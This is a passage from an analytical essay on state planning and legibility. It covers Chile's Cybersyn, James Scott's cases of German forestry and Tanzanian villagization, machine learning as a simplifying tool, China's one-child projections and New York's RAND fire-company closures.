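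The government survived the strike, but nobody can say how much the network contributed. Workers kept factories running, took over some that had closed and organized their own distribution of goods, mostly without direction from Santiago. The strike ended only after Allende made political concessions, including bringing three senior military officers into his cabinet. Shalizi judges, plausibly, that the network gave the government more time and a better bargaining position. He also points out that the coordination made no apparent use of Cyberstride, the operations room or cybernetic theory. The benefit came from fast written communication and a group of people with the authority to act on it.

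A more measurable gain came afterward, when CORFO began using the telex network to send the palace a daily report on production, transport and bottlenecks. The data were a few days old, whereas economic statistics had previously taken six months to collect. This was a huge improvement for ministers, although a few days was still too long for a manager with a broken machine. The reports continued until September 1973.

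### What Flores and Beer concluded

Allende made Flores economy minister after the strike, and Flores believed the network's success was the reason. As minister, he came to think technology could do little to save the government. Cybersyn tracked production, but Chile's worst problems included runaway inflation, falling copper prices, hoarding, a lack of foreign credit and the threat of a coup. He still considered the system useful but gave it less and less of his time.

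Beer drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Within weeks he told Espejo that the full idea was "two orders of magnitude" bigger than Cybersyn. In December he wrote a report that extended cybernetic management from production to distribution and consumption. The workers' improvisation during the strike had impressed him, and he now argued that workers should control Cybersyn and build the factory models, since they knew their plants best. By February 1973 he was complaining that his relationship with Flores had almost completely broken down.

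Flores was right about what the existing system could do. Better production figures could not make foreign banks lend or stop shopkeepers from hoarding. Ashby's law of requisite variety gives a reason to expect this, since a system that measures a dozen things per factory cannot regulate an economy whose main disturbances come from elsewhere. Beer's larger design might have handled more of these disturbances, but nobody built it. Beer later admitted that the model he had used could not adequately represent the changes under Allende.

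In August 1973 the truck owners went on strike again. The network once more helped the government find trucks and open roads, but it could not protect drivers from attack, and twenty people had died by the middle of the month.

### How far the project got

By May 1973 the system included more than a hundred enterprises, at least to some degree, which was a considerable achievement in eighteen months. These made up 26.7% of the nationalized enterprises and earned half of the sector's revenue. But managers at these enterprises didn't necessarily use the results. Espejo and Benadof had no authority to make factories take part, and at Mademsa, a maker of electrical equipment, work on the system stopped as soon as a supportive interventor left.

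The government regularly used only one of the four parts, the telex network. On September 8, 1973, Allende asked for the operations room to be moved to the presidential palace. The military seized power three days later, and Allende died that day. Officers tried to understand the system, failed, and dismantled the room.

Workers had little part in the project. Engineers had instructions to develop the factory models with workers' committees, but they often dealt only with management or condescended to workers. Engineers also chose nearly all the values that would trigger an alert. Training programs for workers had barely started before the coup, and most workers never knew that Cybersyn existed. Mademsa was a partial exception, because employees there used the production figures to argue for bonuses.

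Beer hoped workers' committees would one day use the operations room, but he designed it with men in mind. He replaced keyboards with large buttons partly because he assumed that the men in the chairs couldn't type, and he wanted to remove the "girl" who would otherwise type for them. Tomás Kohn, an engineer who modeled textile factories, wrote to Beer in April 1973 that he had not met one manager who was really motivated by the project's central idea. He thought managers accepted the work only as a way to make traditional management more effective.

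### The charge of central control

The project became public in January 1973, and much of the coverage was hostile. The Chilean magazine *Ercilla* ran an article about "Mr. Beer's Big Brother", and the right-wing weekly *Qué Pasa* announced that the government was controlling Chileans by computer. In Britain, *New Scientist* warned that success would give Beer one of the most powerful weapons in history. The American computing expert Herb Grosch refused to believe that Beer's team could get a new model on that scale working within a few months on what he called Chile's "strange and primitive" hardware and software. He added that it was good for humanity that the idea was so far only a nightmare.

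Beer replied that centralization and decentralization were a false choice. He said a body would die if its organs ignored the brain, or if its brain had to run every organ. He argued that each unit should have as much freedom as the survival of the whole allowed, and that this amount, which he called effective freedom, could in principle be calculated. A warning to higher management did threaten a factory's independence, but he thought failing to give one could be worse.

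With this argument, Beer answers the claim that any central monitoring is oppressive, but he doesn't address who decides what the whole needs. His colleagues had raised that problem before he made the argument in a lecture. Espejo told him that society involved power as well as control, and that a cybernetics that ignored power might serve repression. Beer replied that he couldn't write his next book in one lecture.

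The critics greatly overestimated what Cybersyn could do in 1973. It received only a dozen figures from each factory, and they arrived late, so it would have been of little use to a police state. Their concern about the design was better founded, because a factory's protection depended on officials in Santiago choosing to wait, which they did not do. Brazil's military government and South Africa's apartheid government seem to have noticed the potential for control, since both invited Beer to build something similar. In April 1973 he wrote that his tools could become instruments of oppression if an old system of government adopted them piecemeal.

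### Medina's five lessons

In *Rethinking algorithmic regulation*, Medina uses Cybersyn to examine "algorithmic regulation", a proposal by the publisher Tim O'Reilly. Under this proposal, a government defines an outcome, measures it in real time, uses algorithms to adjust its actions, and periodically checks whether the algorithms work. Cybersyn had the first three steps in some form, although people made the adjustments, and the coup came before anyone could properly check whether the system worked. Medina draws five lessons from the project, but acknowledges that some of her argument is speculative because nobody knows how Cybersyn would have worked in the long run.

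Medina argues that a government can get engineers to design for social aims that a market would neglect. Cybersyn's design supports this. Allende's government wanted to raise employment, so the system didn't automate anyone's job, and Beer felt free to imagine workers running it. But the government's aims had much less effect on what engineers did inside the factories.

**Older technology has value.** The telex network is strong evidence for this, since machines from a storeroom did more for the government than the computer did. But slow processing on old equipment was one reason Cyberstride's warnings came too late.

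**Decentralized control needs privacy protection.** Because Cybersyn collected so few figures, officials in Santiago could not see most of what happened in a factory. Medina thinks modern systems should likewise collect only what they need. But Chile collected so little largely because typing and processing numbers was expensive, and now it costs almost nothing. The only protection Beer deliberately designed, the time limit before an alert moved up to a higher level, failed in practice. Cybersyn therefore supports privacy rules mainly by showing that a safeguard can fail when it depends on good intentions.

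**People should be able to see how the algorithm works.** Workers who had built the model of their own factory would have understood how the system judged it, and might have been able to challenge its alerts. But workers hardly ever built the models, so Cybersyn didn't test this idea. Medina also warns that if workers put their knowledge into software, managers might later use it against them.

**Technology should be designed together with the organization around it.** This lesson has the best support. Beer complained throughout that people saw Cybersyn as a set of gadgets, when he wanted to change how Chile managed its economy. The telex machines were most useful during the strike, when Flores also changed who met, who reported to whom and who could give orders. In ordinary times, the organization had barely changed, and few managers acted on Cyberstride's warnings.

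The pattern recurred in Uruguay, where a team in the late 1980s adapted Cyberstride's forecasting method to track indicators for the president's office. Espejo admired the result, which did inform national decisions. But he found no sign that the government had used the viable system model to reorganize itself, which was the part of the work Beer cared about most.

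## Why did schemes to make society legible fail?

Soviet ministries blocked OGAS and a coup ended Cybersyn, so neither system was used to reorganize a country. The schemes that James C. Scott studied did get that far. Officials surveyed forests, farms and villages, reduced them on paper to a few standard categories, and then rebuilt them to match.

*Seeing Like a State* (Scott, 1998) begins with early modern rulers who knew so little about their subjects' land, harvests and even names that they struggled to tax them. In seventeenth-century France, communities often paid nothing toward the main land tax, and none paid more than a third of its assessment. States gradually dealt with this by introducing permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, and maps of who owned each field.

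Records like these have to leave out nearly everything. A tax map might show who owns a field but not the neighbors who have always grazed their cows there after the harvest. The omission does no harm while nobody uses the map. But if courts start treating it as the law, the neighbors lose their grazing and the village changes to match the map.

### A forest made for counting

Scott's model case is German forestry. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony feared a wood shortage and wanted to know how much timber their forests could supply each year. To count the trees, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann had assistants walk side by side through a sample plot with nails in five colors, one for each size of tree, and tag every tree they passed. An assistant who set out with 200 nails for the largest size and came back with 140 had passed 60 such trees. If the plot covered a fiftieth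 of the forest, the whole forest had about 3,000 trees of that size. Mathematicians then drew up tables of how much wood a standard tree of each size contained, so a forester could estimate the yield without leaving his office.

The foresters then grew forests that suited the tables. They cleared the underbrush and planted a single species in straight rows, all in the same year. They preferred the Norway spruce, which is hardy, grows fast and sells well. About three-quarters of the old forest had been broadleaf trees. Peasants had relied on the old forest for grazing, food, raw materials and medicines, and they lost most of these.

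The first crop was a huge success for the owners. It reversed the decline in the wood supply, and foresters around the world copied the method. Problems appeared only after the second crop was planted, about a century from the start. Over two or three generations, pure spruce stands lost 20 to 30% of their production. The first crop had been living off soil the old forest built up, and clearing the dead wood and litter had stopped that soil from renewing itself.

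Relying on one species also made losing the whole forest more likely. Suppose each species has a one-in-ten chance per generation of catching a disease that wipes it out. A pure spruce forest has a one-in-ten chance of losing every tree. A forest divided equally among four species, each with its own disease, also loses a tenth of its trees on average, but its chance of losing them all is (1/10)⁴, or one in 10,000. The real spruce forests did worse than in this example, because insects that specialize in spruce had so much of it to eat. Foresters tried to repair the damage by putting up nest boxes for the missing birds and bringing in ant colonies.

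The case is a little weaker than Scott suggests. A fall of 20 to 30% from a very large first crop may still leave more timber than the overcut woods had produced before. He also calls the worst results of spruce planting *Waldsterben* ("forest death"), a word Germans mostly know from the 1980s, when it referred to damage they blamed on air pollution. The forests are better evidence that delayed results can hide a bad policy. A spruce crop could take eighty years to mature, so a forester could follow the wrong policy for his whole career and still have an excellent record when he retired.

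### Tanzania's planned villages

When Tanganyika, the mainland of today's Tanzania, became independent in 1961, about 11 million of its 12 million rural people lived scattered across the countryside. Its leader, Julius Nyerere, wanted them to live in villages, where the government could provide schools, clinics, clean water and tractors. This was a sensible aim, and Scott accepts that the state could not have delivered these services efficiently to scattered homesteads. For years Nyerere insisted that nobody should be forced to move. But few moved, and in December 1973 he made village living compulsory.

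By Julius Nyerere's own count, the number of Tanzanians living in villages rose from 2 million in 1973 to 9.1 million in June 1975, and later to 13 million in 7,684 villages. Scott estimates that the campaign relocated at least 5 million people. The figures differ partly because officials in some areas simply declared existing settlements to be planned villages.

Elsewhere, soldiers and militia loaded families onto trucks and often burned their houses to stop them from going back. In an earlier regional campaign, planners had been given one day to design each village, and the national campaign put them under even more pressure. They preferred sites along main roads because officials could easily reach and inspect them. About 60% of the new villages were on semiarid land that could not support permanent farming. Many farmers now lived too far from their fields to guard the crops against pests,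 and crowding encouraged cholera and livestock disease.

Officials also simplified the fields. Tanzanian farmers often grew coffee among bananas and beans, but agricultural officers wanted one crop per field, in straight rows, even as evidence grew that some mixtures were productive and good for the soil. An officer can assess a field of pure coffee at a glance, but a mixed field takes much longer.

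The fate of the Ruvuma Development Association suggests that the ruling party valued control more than cooperation. Young local activists began founding its fifteen communal villages in 1960, and Nyerere held one up as an example to the country. Then the authorities ordered every family to grow an acre of tobacco, which the villagers considered hard work for no profit. They protested, and in 1968 the party banned the association and seized its property.

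Tanzania had to import huge amounts of food from 1973 through 1975. Nyerere said the 1.2 billion shillings spent on it would have bought a cow for every family. Villagization, which Scott blames, can explain only part of the shortage, because there was also a severe drought and the imports began in 1973, before the order at the end of that year made villagization compulsory. The badly chosen sites are stronger evidence against the campaign, because their land was unsuitable whatever the weather.

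### Four conditions for disaster

Scott argues that the worst disasters happen only when four conditions occur together. The first is administrative ordering, the standard records and categories that make a society legible. The second is a high-modernist ideology, which he distinguishes from science because its believers were not skeptical enough to test their plans. The third is an authoritarian state willing to use force. The fourth is a civil society too weak to resist, often after a war, a revolution or an economic collapse.

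The first condition is present in every modern state, and Scott considers it vital to welfare and freedom. He lists the second separately, but it is hard to distinguish from the first. In a shorter version of the argument, quoted in *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), Scott combines the two into one element, administrative ordering pursued with far greater ambition. So there may be no clear point at which good record-keeping becomes high modernism.

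The history of giant wheat farms shows how much the last two conditions matter. In 1918 Thomas Campbell started a mechanized farm of 95,000 acres in Montana, with money that the financier J. P. Morgan helped to raise. Drought and falling prices cost Morgan $1 million, and the farm never proved more efficient than family farms. Ten years later, three Americans spent two weeks in a Chicago hotel room planning an even larger farm for the Soviet government. The farm, Verblud, covered 375,000 acres near Rostov-on-Don and also failed economically.

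Until 1930, the two countries had made much the same mistake. But that year the Soviet government began forcing the whole countryside into collective farms, and sent 25,000 urban Communists and workers with full powers to requisition grain. It exported 4.8 million tons of grain that year and 5.2 million the next, and a famine followed. According to the economist Brad DeLong's review, *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), Scott found the high estimates of about ten million deaths credible. Later studies tend to give lower figures, though still in the millions.

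However, collectivization achieved several of Stalin's goals. It let the state decide what farmers grew, take much of the harvest and break the peasants' political power. People who call it a failure are judging it by a different goal, such as feeding people.

Scott's conditions also fit the two computer projects reasonably well. Chile had a hostile press and truck owners who could bring the country to a halt, so Cybersyn was never likely to become a catastrophe. In the Soviet Union, the ministries could resist OGAS, even though citizens could not have. Today, people who dislike how a British AI tool has summarized their views can complain to a newspaper or vote against the government. The United Arab Emirates plans to have AI advise on every cabinet item, but it has no political parties, so people there have less protection.

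### Metis

The four conditions explain how a bad plan gets so far, but not why it is bad. Scott explains that with *metis*, a Greek word he uses for practical skill that people learn by experience in a particular place. He argues that every formal system depends on metis, including those whose designers ignore it. His simplest evidence is the work-to-rule strike, in which employees follow every regulation exactly and production nearly stops. This happens because the rules were never enough to run the factory, and workers had been filling the gaps in ways nobody wrote down.

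British colonial officials in the lower Shire Valley, in what is now Malawi, told farmers to plant on ridges to stop soil erosion, but the farmers refused. Later research supported the farmers. Ridges on sandy soil collapsed and made bigger gullies in the rainy season, while in the dry season they dried out quickly and attracted white ants, which ate the roots.

After the Second World War, Britain and a subsidiary of Unilever planned to clear 3 million acres of Tanganyika for peanuts. They spent nine weeks on the field survey, much of which they did from the air, and ran no trials. By 1950 they had cleared less than a tenth of the land and harvested fewer peanuts than they had planted as seed. The involvement of a large private company shows that socialist governments weren't alone in making this kind of mistake.

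Metis, the practical knowledge people gain from experience, often has no value outside the place where they learned it. A farmer in Tigray, in the Ethiopian highlands, might grow fifteen crops a season and know how each would do on every plot. In the 1980s, the Ethiopian government moved highland farmers to distant lowland camps, where they became unskilled laborers who depended on officials for food. The officials could easily have concluded that peasants were helpless and needed more supervision.

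The political scientist Henry Farrell points out in *High Modernism made our world* that Scott clearly preferred practical knowledge. Some readers suspect him of romanticizing it. Scott replies that such knowledge often goes along with domination and exclusion, and that he claims only that formal plans need some of it to work. The Shire Valley case supports this narrower claim, but it doesn't show that farmers are usually right and agronomists usually wrong.

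### Did Scott just pick the failures?

DeLong asks why Scott's book opens with German forestry when he could have chosen English farming a century or so earlier. People there had learned from systematic experiments which crop rotations and soil nutrients would keep yields high. A book about that would have left readers with a much better opinion of applied science.

This objection damages some of Scott's claims more than others. If he says that four conditions are necessary for a disaster, he can test the claim on disasters alone, by checking that all four are present each time. But he also writes that authoritarian schemes "inevitably fail" when they exclude local knowledge. To support that, he would have to look for schemes that excluded it and succeeded, and his book is about fiascos. The book also can't show how often large plans fail, and some central optimization has worked. Scott replies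 that he never meant to condemn all planning, and he notes that high-modernist ideas could encourage reform where planners had to negotiate with organized citizens.

DeLong mainly complains that Scott repeats Friedrich Hayek's argument about local knowledge while barely acknowledging Hayek. Farrell (2007), in *DeLong, Scott and Hayek*, replies that Scott's book does give his reasons for disagreeing with Hayek, and that they are partly convincing. Scott thinks big markets erase local differences just as states do, except that companies simplify only when it is profitable.

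A second objection is that legibility saves lives. England began national registration of deaths in 1837, and during the cholera epidemic of 1854 the London doctor John Snow used the registers to compare the customers of two water companies. Cholera killed 315 people per 10,000 houses supplied by one company and 37 per 10,000 supplied by the other. This was strong evidence that cholera spread through water, and Snow could hardly have gathered it without a list of the dead and their addresses. But the registers didn't record which company supplied each house, so he had to find out by going door to door.

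In *Socializing Data* (2022), the economist Diane Coyle argues that governments had too little legibility in the Covid-19 pandemic. She thinks they could have done much more to prevent unequal health outcomes if they had linked records of people's health, jobs, ethnicity and housing. She also warns that official categories shape what governments pursue. Gross domestic product, for example, leaves out housework and nature, and governments that aimed to raise it paid too little attention to how growth affected the environment.

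Scott would accept most of this, since he lists public health and poor relief among the benefits of legibility. His book explains well what can go wrong, but it offers little help in deciding whether a particular database is worth having.

### Does machine learning change the mechanism?

Computers have revived the hope of seeing a whole society at once. Coyle mentions that the British government elected in 2019 set up a control room at its center, and that the military hired a company to build a simulation of the entire country. The new systems don't have to rely on categories such as Beckmann's five sizes of tree. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, use "high-tech modernism" to mean organizing social, economic and political life with machine learning. They see two big differences between it and the older, bureaucratic modernism.

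First, machine learning uses narrower categories than a bureaucracy did, and they adjust automatically. Netflix sorts its viewers into more than 2,000 groups and moves them between groups as their habits change. Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade concede that machine learning therefore strips away much less information.

Second, people often can't see the categories they are put in, which makes those categories harder to resist. Tanzanian villagers knew what the government was doing to them, and some ran away. When American lenders refused loans to whole neighborhoods, many of them Black, anyone with a map could see it and organize against it. Lenders later switched to individual credit scores, and some now use signals as weak as the average charge of an applicant's phone battery. A rejected applicant may never learn the reason, let alone find others rejected for the same one.

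This seems to be a real change, and it could make Scott's fourth condition easier to meet even in a democracy. But Farrell and Fourcade support the claim mainly with examples from companies, which have commercial reasons for secrecy. A government can publish its categories and give reasons for its decisions if the law requires it. The economist William Janeway (2023) cautions in *High-Tech Modernism* that the idea seems designed for advanced and more or less liberal societies, and he asks for more attention to the limits of machine learning.

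Officials may not understand the new categories either. A Prussian forester could check his table by walking into the forest. With AI, according to the Belfer Center's *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, the simplified picture may be usable by another machine but make no sense to the person in charge. The same essay describes a New York restaurant named Thai Food Near Me, after the phrase people type into a search engine. The owners changed a real thing to suit a classification, much as the foresters did, though nobody ordered them to.

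#### What a model leaves out

In May 2026 Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argued that AI models belong in the same category as markets and bureaucracies, because all of them make a complicated world manageable by discarding detail. A price leaves out nearly everything about how someone made a product, a census form leaves out most of a person's life, and a language model keeps a compressed version of the patterns in its training text. On this view, better technology changes which details are lost and who suffers as a result, but some details will always be lost.

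Statistical models also have a particular weakness. Developers train them to do well on average, which can mean accepting worse results in rare cases to get better ones in common cases. The Shire Valley ridges make a convenient example. Suppose a ministry advises 1,000 farms. On 900 of them, which have clay soil, ridges add 10 sacks to the harvest. On the other 100, which have sandy soil, ridges cost 40 sacks. If the ministry's data doesn't include soil type, the best it can do is to recommend ridges to everyone, for a total gain of

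900 × 10 − 100 × 40 = 5,000 sacks.

The model worked as designed, but a hundred families have lost much of their harvest. If the data included soil type, the ministry could recommend ridges only on clay. The gain would rise to 9,000 sacks, and nobody would lose. More detail helps everyone in this case, but more computing power cannot replace data that nobody recorded.

The missing detail can also benefit whoever controls the categories. Farrell and Shalizi point to nineteenth-century Chicago, where the owners of grain elevators sorted wheat into a few grades. They mixed just enough good wheat into poor wheat to push it into a higher grade and kept the difference in price. Farmers suspected that they were losing money but found it hard to explain how.

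#### The case for free text

Language models weaken one part of Scott's argument. His officials had to choose their categories before collecting any data, because clerks could only count answers that fitted the form. If the form had no box for soil, the ministry would not learn which farms had sandy soil. A language model can work from whatever people write. A farmer might write that the ridges wash away in the first heavy rain, and a model could pick out similar letters and suggest that those farms have something in common. The ministry could return to the same letters a year later with a question about ants. Farrell and Shalizi themselves expect such models to be remarkably good at connecting information scattered across a large organization.

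They worry, however, that a model will report the common complaints and miss a rare one that matters. That danger is greatest when officials ask for a one-page summary of 10,000 letters. Models are now cheap enough to read every letter separately and flag the unusual ones, so whether rare complaints are missed depends increasingly on what officials request. Officials will still need categories when they act, because a ministry has to pay a grant or refuse it, and applicants deserve to know the rule in advance. Free text lets officials delay that simplification until they have more information.

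How much this would have helped in Tanzania depends on why villagization failed. Scott believes that even with more time and skill, the state could not have gathered and digested all the knowledge behind the way its farmers lived. A language model would improve the odds, at least for knowledge that people can put into words. But officials also ignored much of what people did tell them. Farrell and Fourcade write that the public noticed the failures of high modernism, but those in charge mostly disregarded its views. For example, the Ruvuma villagers explained why they didn't want to grow tobacco, and the party understood them but banned their association.

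## What happened when governments acted on a computed plan?

The officials who moved Tanzania's villagers had no computer model, but the governments of China and New York City both acted on mathematical results. China limited most couples to one child after missile scientists projected its population a hundred years ahead. New York City closed fire companies with the help of a formula for how long a fire engine takes to arrive.

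### From missiles to births

Song Jian, who had trained in Moscow, was one of China's leading experts on missile guidance. His field was control theory, a close relative of cybernetics that studies how to adjust one part of a system, such as a rocket's thrust, so that the whole system follows the best path. Bacaër (2011), in *China’s one-child policy (1980)*, traces his interest in population to a 1978 engineering congress in Helsinki, where he found Europeans applying control theory to birth rates. They were worried by *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that used a computer model to argue that the world economy was heading for catastrophe. One Dutch paper of this kind looked for the birth rate that would bring a population to a chosen age profile "as quickly as possible". Freakonomics' *The Academic Origins of China's One Child Policy* suggests that this paper may have inspired Song.

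Back in China, Song formed a small team with Yu Jingyuan and Li Guangyuan. Their model moves the population forward one year at a time. Some people of each age die, the rest get a year older, and the women have children:

births = *b* × 0.487 × (*h*₁₅*P*₁₅ + *h*₁₆*P*₁₆ + …)

Here *P*₁₅ is the number of people aged 15, 0.487 is the share who are female, *h*₁₅ is the share of a woman's children born when she is 15, and *b* is the number of children she has in her lifetime. Suppose there are 10 million people aged 25, and women have a tenth of their children at that age. If *b* is 2, the 4.87 million women aged 25 have 974,000 babies that year.

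The team took every input except *b* from surveys and held those inputs fixed. They tried several values of *b*, keeping each constant for a simulated century. This took many thousands of calculations, and hardly anyone in China outside the military had a computer that could do them.

| Children per woman | Projected population |
|---|---|
| 3.0 (the team's figure for 1975) | 4.26 billion in 2080 |
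| 2.3 (the team's figure for 1978) | 2.12 billion in 2080 |
| 2.0 | Peak of 1.53 billion around 2050 |
| 1.5 | Peak of 1.17 billion around 2030 |
| 1.0 | Peak of 1.05 billion around 2000 |

China had 980 million people in 1980, so the population more than quadruples in the top row. Compounding explains most of this. At the death rates of the time, 2.19 children per woman would keep a population steady in the long run. At 3.0 children per woman, each generation is 3.0/2.19 ≈ 1.37 times as large as the last, so the population roughly triples over three and a half generations. Much of the remaining growth comes from the many young Chinese who had yet to have children.

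Holding fertility at 3.0 children per woman for a hundred years was strange, because the rate had just halved in a decade. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) reports that Chinese women were having nearly six children each around 1970 and 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade. Even by the team's own figures, 3.0 was out of date before they started work.

### Where the number one came from

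A government can't choose a population target from a projection alone. Song's team also supplied a goal, claiming that the best population for China in about 2080 was 700 million or less. For the population to fall from nearly a billion to 700 million in a century, women would have to average close to one child.

The leadership had a different goal, to keep the population under 1.2 billion in 2000, and that did not require a one-child rule. In the team's own projections, an average of 1.5 children keeps China below 1.2 billion permanently. *The True History of China's Disastrous One-Child Policy* (Whyte, 2015) cites a study from soon after the policy began, which found that two children per couple and a minimum marriage age of 25 would also have met the target. The case for stopping at one child therefore depended heavily on the 700 million figure, which came from the same kind of reasoning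 as *The Limits to Growth* and which few demographers would defend today.

### How the projections reached the leadership

Li presented the results at a population conference in Chengdu in December 1979. The team published them in January, along with a call for a one-child policy, and sent the article to Qian Xuesen, China's top scientist and Song's patron. Qian recommended it to the head of the birth planning administration. The leadership set the 1.2 billion limit in February, and the *People's Daily* printed the projections in March. In April a commission of politicians and specialists concluded that China needed a one-child policy to reach Deng Xiaoping's target for income per person. The party announced the policy in an open letter on September 25, 1980.

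Much of this chronology comes from the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh. Her *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) argues that Song used the resources and prestige of defense science to persuade the leaders that his solution was the only way out. Her book *Just One Child* (2008) adds that embracing science had become essential to the regime's survival. Greenhalgh told Marketplace (2010) that Liang Zhongtang objected in key meetings that many rural families found it unthinkable to have only one child, but Song won.

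Other scholars think she gives Song too much credit. Whyte, Wang and Cai write that the leaders were already considering a one-child policy in 1978, because they wanted income per person to grow faster. Vice Premier Chen Muhua proposed one in 1979 with Deng's support, according to Free Malaysia Today's *The end of China's one-child policy, 10 years later* (2026). That October, two months before the Chengdu conference, Deng told British visitors that the government was encouraging couples to have one child. Officials had already used compulsion in the 1970s. They set limits of two children in cities and three in the countryside, and local workers kept records of women's menstrual cycles to catch forbidden pregnancies early.

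The dates show that Song did not give the leaders the idea. He may still have affected what they did with it, since Bacaër describes them as convinced that they needed tighter control but unsure how tight it should be. The projections most likely made the policy stricter and more uniform, and made it much harder for people like Liang to argue for two children.

### A birth rate as a control

Song's team treated fertility, *b*, as something a government could set, as an engineer sets a rocket's thrust. The equations had no term for why parents want children or for what officials would have to do to stop them from having more. In 1983 China carried out 14.4 million abortions, 20.7 million sterilizations and 17.8 million insertions of intrauterine devices, many of them forced. Fertility still fluctuated through the 1980s, partly because a new marriage law had unintentionally made it easier to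 marry young, so more couples were starting families. Whyte notes that fertility was higher in 1990 than in 1980. From 1984, after widespread resistance, the government let many rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl.

The control has not worked in the other direction either. China allowed all couples two children from 2016 and has since tried to encourage births. But *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals* (2025) reports that neither the looser limits nor the incentives have significantly raised fertility. China had 7.92 million births in 2025, little more than half of the 14.33 million projected for that year when the one-child policy ended, according to Yi (2026), in *Can China reverse its demographic decline?*

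The policy also changed the share of babies who were girls, which the model could not have predicted because the team had assumed a constant 48.7%. Many parents who could have only one or two children wanted to be sure of a son, and sex-selective abortion left China with far more boys than girls.

### How many births did the policy prevent?

Chinese officials have long credited the one-child policy with preventing 400 million births. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?*, traced the figure to a study sponsored by the birth planning agency. The study fitted a straight line to China's birth rate from 1950 to 1970, extended it to 1998, and counted the difference between projected and actual births as births prevented, which came to 338 million. Officials later raised the number to 400 million and moved the starting date from 1970 to 1980, so that the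 one-child policy got credit for the steep fall in the birth rate during the 1970s.

Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019), in *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China*, made a better comparison using a "synthetic China", a weighted average of other countries that matched China on fertility, schooling, life expectancy and other measures before each policy began. The estimated effect is the difference between the real and synthetic China afterward. By this estimate, the birth limits of the 1970s reduced the population by about 85 million by the end of the decade, and the one-child policy had no statistically significant effect.

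Goodkind (2019), in *Formal comment on “Assessing the impact of the ‘one-child policy’ in China”*, objects that South Korea makes up three-quarters of the synthetic China for the one-child period. South Korea's economy was growing, and its birth rate falling, exceptionally fast. Goodkind also thinks Chinese fertility was about to rebound in 1980, because women who had put off having children in the 1970s would have had them later, and because the breakup of the collective farms meant that parents again needed children to support them in old age. His earlier estimate that the policy had resulted in about 400 million fewer people by 2015 assumes a rebound to four children per woman.

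Some rebound seems likely, but a rise of more than one child per woman would have been nearly unprecedented, and Goodkind takes the figure of four from Taiwan. The South Korean comparison is probably wrong in the opposite direction. Even with almost forty years of data, demographers still disagree by about 400 million people about what the policy did, which suggests that a projection to 2080 deserved little confidence.

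The policy's worst error was its goal of 700 million people, which had little justification. Leaving parents' motives out of the model mattered almost as much. Both mistakes persisted because the leaders already wanted strict limits and few people could safely tell them to stop. Local officials then carried out the plan with a brutality that no one had included in the calculations. Song's arithmetic had little to do with the failure. Bad data was not the main problem either, because the team's estimate of fertility in 1978 was lower than later estimates, and more accurate data would have produced an even more alarming projection.

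### New York's fire engines

In 1968 New York's Fire Department began working with the New York City-RAND Institute, a branch of the research organization RAND that studied city problems. Alarms were rising steeply and the city was short of money. The department wanted to know how many fire companies it needed, where to put them, and how many to send to each alarm.

The analysts judged each arrangement largely by how quickly engines arrived. They knew this was a substitute for measuring its effect on deaths and damage, which was difficult because fatal fires are rare and many things affect them. *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) discusses both the use of such proxies and the problem of rare but important events such as deaths.

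*A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times* gives the central formula:

average travel time = *α* + *β* × [*A* / (*n* − *λS*)]^*γ*

*A* is the area of a district and *n* its number of engines. *λ* is the number of alarms per hour and *S* the engine-hours each alarm uses, so on average *λS* engines are busy. The bracket is therefore the area each free engine must cover. The analysts estimated *α*, *β* and *γ* from New York data.

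Suppose two invented districts have similar buildings and ten engines each. East covers 4 square miles and has three engines busy at any time, while West covers 9 square miles and has one busy. Each free engine covers 4/7 ≈ 0.57 square miles in East and 9/9 = 1 in West. Distance grows roughly with the square root of area, so *γ* is ½ here, and *α* is ignored. Travel time in East is then √0.57 ≈ 76% of that in West. If the department closes an engine in East, this rises to √(4/6) ≈ 82%, so travel time is still shorter in East.

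By this measure East can spare an engine, even though its engines are out on calls three times as much. The analysts used a similar method to choose which companies to close. According to a document on the website of UFOA, the fire officers' union, they looked for areas with "favorable response times" that could lose a company and still do as well as other areas of similar hazard. Neighborhoods with many fires tended to have many companies close together, so they were likely to have short travel times and look overstaffed.

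The formula also uses averages. An average of three busy engines may include nights when nine are out and a small fire has time to become a large one. The formula leaves out traffic too, and the analysts had evidence for doing so. *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances* reports a field experiment in which local traffic and the time of day had only minor effects on engines' average speed. There was less evidence connecting arrival times to damage. RAND studied that connection in *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977), using data on 115,000 building fires from 1968 to 1970, but published these "initial findings" more than four years after the first closures.

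In November 1972, New York City's fire department disbanded six of its 375 companies and moved seven others. In the areas with the most fires, it also began sending fewer companies in its initial response to alarms that seemed less serious, according to *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*.

### Did the model burn the Bronx?

By 1980, seven census tracts in the Bronx had lost 97% of their buildings, according to the introduction to Gizmodo's interview with Joe Flood, who wrote a book on the fires. In *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017), the epidemiologists Wallace and Wallace blame the fires largely on the cuts that RAND and the federal housing department recommended between 1969 and 1976.

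That claim is probably too strong. Alarms were already rising sharply in 1968, which is why the project began, so the closures can't have started the rise. *What the New York City Fire Epidemic Can Teach Today's Analysts* (2015), a review of Flood's book, lists other causes, including slum clearance that left neighborhoods abandoned and budget cuts that may have reduced building inspections. Some landlords also paid arsonists to burn buildings that no longer made money. Six companies out of 375 is also a small cut for the city as a whole.

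It may not have been small for the streets around those six, though, and the Wallaces criticize several years of recommendations as well as the first round. To isolate the effect of the closures, a researcher would need to compare neighborhoods that lost a company with equally poor and fire-prone neighborhoods that kept theirs. Such pairs are hard to find if the formula tended to pick the busiest districts. The closures plausibly made a bad situation worse, but there is no reliable estimate of how much.

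New York's main mistake was its choice of goal. The analysts compared districts by how quickly an engine arrived, but residents cared about whether their building survived, and a quick arrival may not save a building where one fire follows another. The travel-time model seems to have been sound for its purpose, and the analysts tested it on real engines. The decision to focus the exercise on savings was political.

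### How a number wins an argument

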